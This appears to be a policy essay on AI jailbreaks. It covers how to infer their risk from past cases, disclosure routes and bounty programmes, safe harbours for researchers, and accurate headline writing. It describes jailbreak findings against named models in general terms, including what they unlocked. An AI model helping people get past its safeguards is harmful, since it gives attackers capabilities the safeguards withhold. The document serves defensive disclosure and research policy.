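Suppose that 60 comparable jailbreaks had caused no known serious harm. If each had a 5% chance of causing serious harm, there would be less than a 5% chance that none of the 60 did, so the true risk per jailbreak is probably below 5%. This assumes that people would have noticed any serious harm. If only half of the serious cases came to light, the same record would rule out only risks above about 10%.

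The jailbreaks also have to be comparable, but the models have changed too much for that. A jailbreak in 2024 could unlock only what a 2024 model could do. If just six of the 60 involved models that could carry out advanced cyberattacks, only those six harmless cases would be relevant, and they are compatible with a *p* of up to about 39%. Six cases are far too few to justify confidence, although the actual danger could be much lower than 39%. Anyone who relies on all 60 is making the same kind of mistake as NASA did with the foam.

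Repeating the same tests on each new model would provide better evidence. If beginners with a jailbroken model did no better on a dangerous task than beginners with a search engine, officials would have good reason to stay calm about that task. But if the jailbroken model gave beginners a larger advantage from one release to the next, staying calm would be complacent even if nobody had yet been hurt. Investigating real misuse would also help, because it can reveal harm that never appears in a public post.

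Hindsight will make complacency look more common than it was. After an attack, investigators will search for earlier jailbreaks that resembled it and will probably find some. They should also count the similar jailbreaks that led to nothing, and ask whether anyone could have told the dangerous ones from the harmless ones at the time. An official who ignored an untested screenshot may have made a reasonable decision, but ignoring an independent finding of serious capability gain would be much harder to excuse.

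## Disclosure and reporting that keep reactions in proportion

Officials can hardly respond well to a jailbreak if all they have is a screenshot. Whether they get better information depends largely on what the finder does with the discovery and how reporters then describe it. Those choices come before the public reacts and are easier to change than people's feelings about risk.

### Four routes for a new jailbreak

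Someone who finds a jailbreak can post it immediately or report it to someone who might fix it. Coordinated disclosure means telling the developer first and the public later, on agreed terms.

| Route | Who learns about it, and when | What the route rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate public post | Everyone at once, including people who would misuse it | Speed and a striking result |
| Coordinated disclosure | The developer first, the public later | A careful report, usually with public credit |
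| Paid bounty | The developer, and often nobody else | Whatever the developer grades as severe |
| Report to a government | Officials, perhaps the developer, and the public only if someone tells it | Credibility and access to officials |

How a jailbreak is disclosed can change how dangerous it is. On Anthropic's draft severity scale, a technique gets the full score for discoverability if it is already public and zero if a trusted reporter keeps it confidential. A hobbyist who posts a working prompt therefore makes the jailbreak more severe.

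Many people post jailbreaks publicly anyway, partly because other ways to report them are hard to find. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports that even experienced researchers struggle to work out where to send a finding, and that developers often have two or three email addresses for different kinds of report. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws. When Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried Google's other reporting channels, they found a thumbs-down button and a legal complaint form with no promise of action, neither of which let them describe how a jailbreak worked.

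OpenAI and Anthropic pay for jailbreaks that get a model to help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, but participants must sign a non-disclosure agreement. Anthropic's agreement covers even jailbreaks it has already fixed. Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bounty programme, asked why anyone would sign one "for the privilege of telling an organization what's wrong with them".

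Anthropic treats cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 differently. It pays nothing for them, but anyone can submit one without signing an agreement, publish it once the two sides have agreed on timing, and tell other affected developers. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference to outside pressure, since Anthropic opened this channel after the government had forced Fable 5 offline. There may also be a better reason for the difference, since a leaked method for making a weapon helps almost nobody except an attacker. That justifies keeping the prompt and the output secret, but not hiding that a jailbreak existed and that the developer fixed it.

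Reports to a government have had very different outcomes. The public first learned of Amazon's finding when Fable 5 became unavailable, whereas OpenAI published the UK AI Security Institute's findings on GPT-5.6 when it launched the model. But only invited testers can examine a model before launch. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on the disclosure of security flaws, notes that the main American civilian cybersecurity agency did not have the same access.

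### Why the rules for software flaws fit jailbreaks badly

In software security, a researcher typically reports a flaw to the company, keeps the details confidential for about 90 days and then publishes them. The deadline gives the company time to fix the flaw and a reason to hurry.

This works because most software flaws are mistakes in particular pieces of code, which a programmer can correct. A jailbreak has no single faulty line, so a patch may miss variations, though a quick partial fix is still worth having. Anthropic concedes that software flaws are generally easier to find and patch. Google has argued that fixing jailbreaks takes long-term work across several disciplines, and that disclosure programmes are therefore the wrong answer. Barton-Cooper and Gleave disagree, because some defences can block a whole class of jailbreaks when given a few examples.

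If the fix is only partial, publishing the prompt on day 90 could help attackers find a version that still works. The finder can instead leave out the prompt and publish what the jailbreak unlocked, how much effort it took and whether the developer responded.

The longer a jailbreak goes undisclosed, the more likely it is that someone else will find it. If there were a 5% chance of that each week, the chance that someone else had found it within 13 weeks would be about 49% (1 − 0.95¹³). Simple techniques are easier to find, so they warrant shorter disclosure deadlines, especially when the developer can block them quickly.

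A single jailbreak may also work on many companies' models. If five developers each have an independent 90% chance of fixing it in time, the chance that all five succeed is only 59% (0.9⁵). Publishing when the first developer is ready exposes the other four, but waiting for the slowest leaves users uninformed.

In 2026, the security company Wiz got different responses from companies about a flaw in six AI coding assistants. The flaw let a malicious project trick users into approving changes to files elsewhere on their computers. By early July, Amazon, Cursor and Google had fixed it, and two smaller companies were still working on it. Anthropic disputed that it was a vulnerability, though it had added relevant warnings to its product days before Wiz's report. Companies have even more room to disagree about a jailbreak than about an ordinary software flaw like this one, because they must also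 judge whether the output is dangerous.

### Sending one report to everyone affected

Longpre, Zhu and colleagues compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws, run by developers, security agencies and incident databases. Only three let people report anonymously. The forms ranged from 7 questions to 53. Only two included a question about whether the finder had published the flaw or was about to, which recipients need to know to judge its urgency. They found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors, even when the same flaw probably affects the competitors' systems.

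FLARE-AI, a free tool built after consultation with 49 experts, turns one form into a standard report of an AI flaw. The form has only six required questions and asks early whether the flaw has already hurt anyone and whether someone could exploit it deliberately. The finder can then send the report to several developers, agencies and databases at once, or download it and send it privately.

The tool should save honest researchers a lot of typing, but it could also send a mistaken report to more people, faster. Its makers have not yet measured whether it leads to more reports or quicker fixes.

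Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent clearinghouse to grade each jailbreak, notify every affected developer and the relevant governments at the same time, allow a limited period for fixes, and then help the finder publish and get paid. They base the idea on the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, which has done similar work for software since 1988. In the meantime, they ask developers to publish their grading rules, allow appeals to an independent expert, and let researchers describe their findings in general terms after a fix.

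The clearinghouse would also publish how many jailbreaks it received for each model, how severe they were and how long the fixes took. This may be the most useful thing it does for the public, who now see individual successes without knowing how typical they are. But Barton-Cooper and Gleave expect the developers to fund the bounties, so the clearinghouse would need firm rules to stop developers from influencing the grades.

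A US executive order of June 2026 gave the Treasury 30 days to form a body with a similar name, an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse, mainly to coordinate the search for software flaws in critical infrastructure. Ilona Cohen, chief legal and policy officer of HackerOne, which runs bounty programmes for other companies, warned that the clearinghouse might collect information, hold meetings and then stall.

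### Protection for researchers who act in good faith

Researchers who test safeguards often break a developer's terms of service, because the terms forbid the output they are trying to get. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) reports that some researchers had lost their accounts at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney. Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist who had investigated whether its image generator plagiarised other people's work.

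They also described less visible effects. Some researchers showed their findings only to close contacts, and some had an incentive to study milder attacks because dangerous ones might get them into trouble. This evidence came from informal conversations among the researchers and their colleagues, so it doesn't show how common these effects were. It does suggest that published research is biased toward milder attacks, which is a problem because criminals have little reason to care about losing an account.

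Under the proposed legal safe harbour, a company would promise not to sue researchers who follow its disclosure rules. Under the technical safe harbour, it would also try not to suspend their accounts, and would offer a transparent appeal if it did. Researchers would have to justify their conduct afterwards, so anyone who used a jailbreak to do harm would lose the protection.

In 2024, Meta and Anthropic reserved the right to decide what counted as good faith, so researchers whose results embarrassed either company had to trust it to judge them fairly. The proposal would let universities or non-profits approve researchers instead, and hold those institutions responsible for any misuse.

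Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) still found that no major developer offered comprehensive protection. HackerOne announced a standard safe harbour for AI research in January 2026. Companies that adopt it promise not to take legal action against researchers and to support them if someone else does. The Justice Department said in 2022 that it would not prosecute good-faith security research, but researchers in the United States may still need this protection because, according to Cohen in CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*, the department's policy doesn't necessarily cover all AI research. HackerOne's framework is voluntary, and as late as August, Barton-Cooper and Gleave warned that existing protections might not cover jailbreaks.

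### The jailbreak that Pliny kept back

In July 2026, shortly after Fable 5 returned, Pliny the Liberator said they were keeping a universal jailbreak private for fear of more "model bans". Pliny publishes jailbreaks partly to show that restrictions are futile, and a demonstration that causes everyone to lose access to a model defeats that purpose.

Pliny may have been reacting to a misunderstanding, since Amazon's private report had prompted the suspension. Others made the same mistake, including 0DIN, Mozilla's bounty programme for AI flaws, which wrote that a viral jailbreak by Pliny had brought the model to a regulator's attention.

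The decision shows that regulation can affect demonstrators as well as developers. If Pliny's claim is true, fewer people could copy the jailbreak, which is a benefit. However, if the finder shows the jailbreak to no one, nobody else can check it and the developer can't fix it. Announcing it without details also gives the public a reason to worry and almost no evidence to assess.

Fear of bans also makes an absence of demonstrations harder to interpret. The layperson in the earlier example thought there was a 30% chance that a new model was breakable. If 90% of breakable models produce a demonstration, seeing none should lower that estimate to about 5%. If fear of bans cuts that share to 60%, seeing none should lower the estimate only to about 18%. After a quiet month, an official might mistake hobbyists' caution for better safeguards.

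Aviation regulators faced a similar problem with pilots who hid their mistakes. Since the 1970s, American pilots have been able to report many unintentional violations confidentially to NASA and usually avoid a penalty. A comparable rule for AI would let developers and researchers report a jailbreak without automatically triggering regulatory action against the model, though officials would still need the power to act on severe ones.

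### Whether quiet disclosure lets companies ignore problems

The main objection to private reporting is that companies can ignore it. SpaceXAI never properly answered Barton-Cooper's report, and General Motors was slow to fix a car hack that stayed out of the news. Companies may have a legal reason to stay silent, because a written record that they knew of a danger could help someone sue them for negligence.

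There is good evidence that publicity speeds up software fixes. Ashish Arora and colleagues reported in 2010 that once a flaw became public, a company was nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment. The effect may be smaller for jailbreaks because they are harder to patch, but AI developers also care about their reputations.

This argument is strong against permanent secrecy but much weaker against coordinated disclosure, where the threat of publication makes the company hurry. The deadline has to be real, so a finder who gets no answer should be free to tell governments and other developers, and then to publish the result without the prompt. Barton-Cooper eventually did roughly this, describing the ignored report in an article ten months later.

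Laws can also put pressure on developers, regardless of how long a finder is willing to wait before publishing. Starting in 2028, an Illinois law passed in July 2026 will require large AI developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, or 24 if people are in imminent danger, and to undergo independent audits every year. Reports to a state agency would not replace publication, but they would make it harder for developers to hide a problem.

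### Fear with and without a remedy

The wording of reports about a public jailbreak matters. In 1992 the communication researcher Kim Witte proposed the extended parallel process model to explain why frightening messages make people careful only some of the time.

People first judge how serious a threat is and how likely it is to affect them. *A Tailored Motivational Messages Library*, which applies the model to treatment for sleep apnoea, explains that people who find a threat trivial or irrelevant ignore the message and never consider the remedy. If the threat worries them, they judge whether the recommended action would work and whether they could do it. If they believe both, they try to control the danger. Otherwise they try to control their fear. *Vaccine Perceptions Outweigh Emotional Flow in Predicting HPV Vaccination Intentions* lists avoiding the subject, rejecting the message and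 playing down the threat among the ways people control fear.

*Threatening communication* (2013), a meta-analysis by Gjalt-Jorn Peters, Robert Ruiter and Gerjo Kok, tested the central prediction by pooling earlier experiments. Only six qualified, because each had to vary the threat and the remedy separately and measure what people did. A stronger threat changed behaviour only when people had a workable remedy (by 0.31 standard deviations), and a better remedy changed it only when the threat was high (by 0.71).

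In 2015, Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues published a much larger meta-analysis, covering 127 papers and about 27,000 people. They also found that frightening messages worked better with a remedy, but messages without one still had some effect on average, and they found no conditions under which fear backfired. They counted attitudes and intentions as well as behaviour, which may explain part of the disagreement. The advice to include a remedy is therefore well supported, and *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors* cites three more meta-analyses in its favour. The claim that fear without a remedy leads to denial has much weaker support.

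Most of this research concerns health, but *When information security depends on font size* tested several versions of a security warning on about 1,500 participants. A prominent, frightening warning produced more fear and stronger intentions to take precautions than a faint, mild one. The differences were small, at about 2% of the total variation, and people don't always do what they intend.

The model fits some jailbreak stories better than others. Readers can stop sharing secrets with a chatbot that leaks private information, but they can do very little on learning that one helped plan a bombing, and advice to check its answers wouldn't address that danger. An article about that jailbreak should explain what the developer has fixed and what officials could do next, such as ordering an independent test. If nobody has fixed the problem, reporters should say so rather than invent a remedy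 to make readers feel better.

### Base rates, comparisons and a better headline

A base rate is how often something happens. In 1995, British authorities warned that newer contraceptive pills doubled the risk of dangerous blood clots. The risk had risen from about 1 in 7,000 women to 2 in 7,000, but many women heard only that it had doubled and stopped taking the pill. Gerd Gigerenzer and colleagues cite an estimate of 13,000 additional abortions in England and Wales the following year.

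People also reason better with counts than with percentages. In 2017, Michelle McDowell and Perke Jacobs combined 20 years of experiments and found that about 24% of people solved Bayes' rule problems when they saw counts, such as "10 out of every 1,000", compared with 4% when they saw probabilities. Most people still got the problems wrong even with counts, so a reporter should state the conclusion as well as the numbers.

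Statistics can partly offset a vivid example. Angela Fagerlin, Catharine Wang and Peter Ubel found in 2005 that patients' stories swayed people's choice between two heart treatments in a hypothetical scenario, but had much less influence when people also saw a picture of the success rates. A jailbreak screenshot is similar to a patient's story. If whoever found the jailbreak counted their attempts, they could add some of the missing context by reporting, for example, that it worked in 3 of 200.

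Comparisons between models also help keep reactions in proportion. 0DIN reported 130 working jailbreaks for Claude Opus 4.7, 91 for Opus 4.8 and 11 for Fable 5. These counts show that the safeguards had improved a great deal but that people could still get past them. Readers would also want to know how many jailbreaks 0DIN had tried on each model. The count for Fable 5 is a minimum because the suspension cut short 0DIN's tests.

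The Schneier on Security headline "Anthropic's Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days" is short and defensible, but it omits everything a reader needs to judge the danger. The post treats the guardrails as a guarantee against cyberattacks, whereas Anthropic had aimed only to make jailbreaks narrow or very expensive. Daily Security Review's headline, "Anthropic Disputes Jailbreak Claim Against Claude Fable 5", at least shows that the public claim is disputed, but it also leaves out what the jailbreak could do.

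Anthropic's severity criteria suggest what to add. For the Amazon finding, an accurate version might be:

> **Amazon researchers get past a Fable 5 safeguard; Anthropic says weaker models find the same software flaws**
>
> The method was easy to use but produced routine security work. It is unclear whether the method could unlock anything more dangerous.

This version covers capability gain, ease of use, and the uncertainty over breadth. It also makes clear that the reassuring comparison comes from a company with an interest in it. But it is longer and will probably lose some readers.

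Accurate wording can also make a story more alarming. "OpenAI model jailbroken" would have understated what the UK AI Security Institute found in GPT-5.6. A better headline would be "Government testers unlock new OpenAI model's hacking skills, often within hours", followed by a sentence explaining that the testers had inside access and that OpenAI had blocked the attacks they reported.
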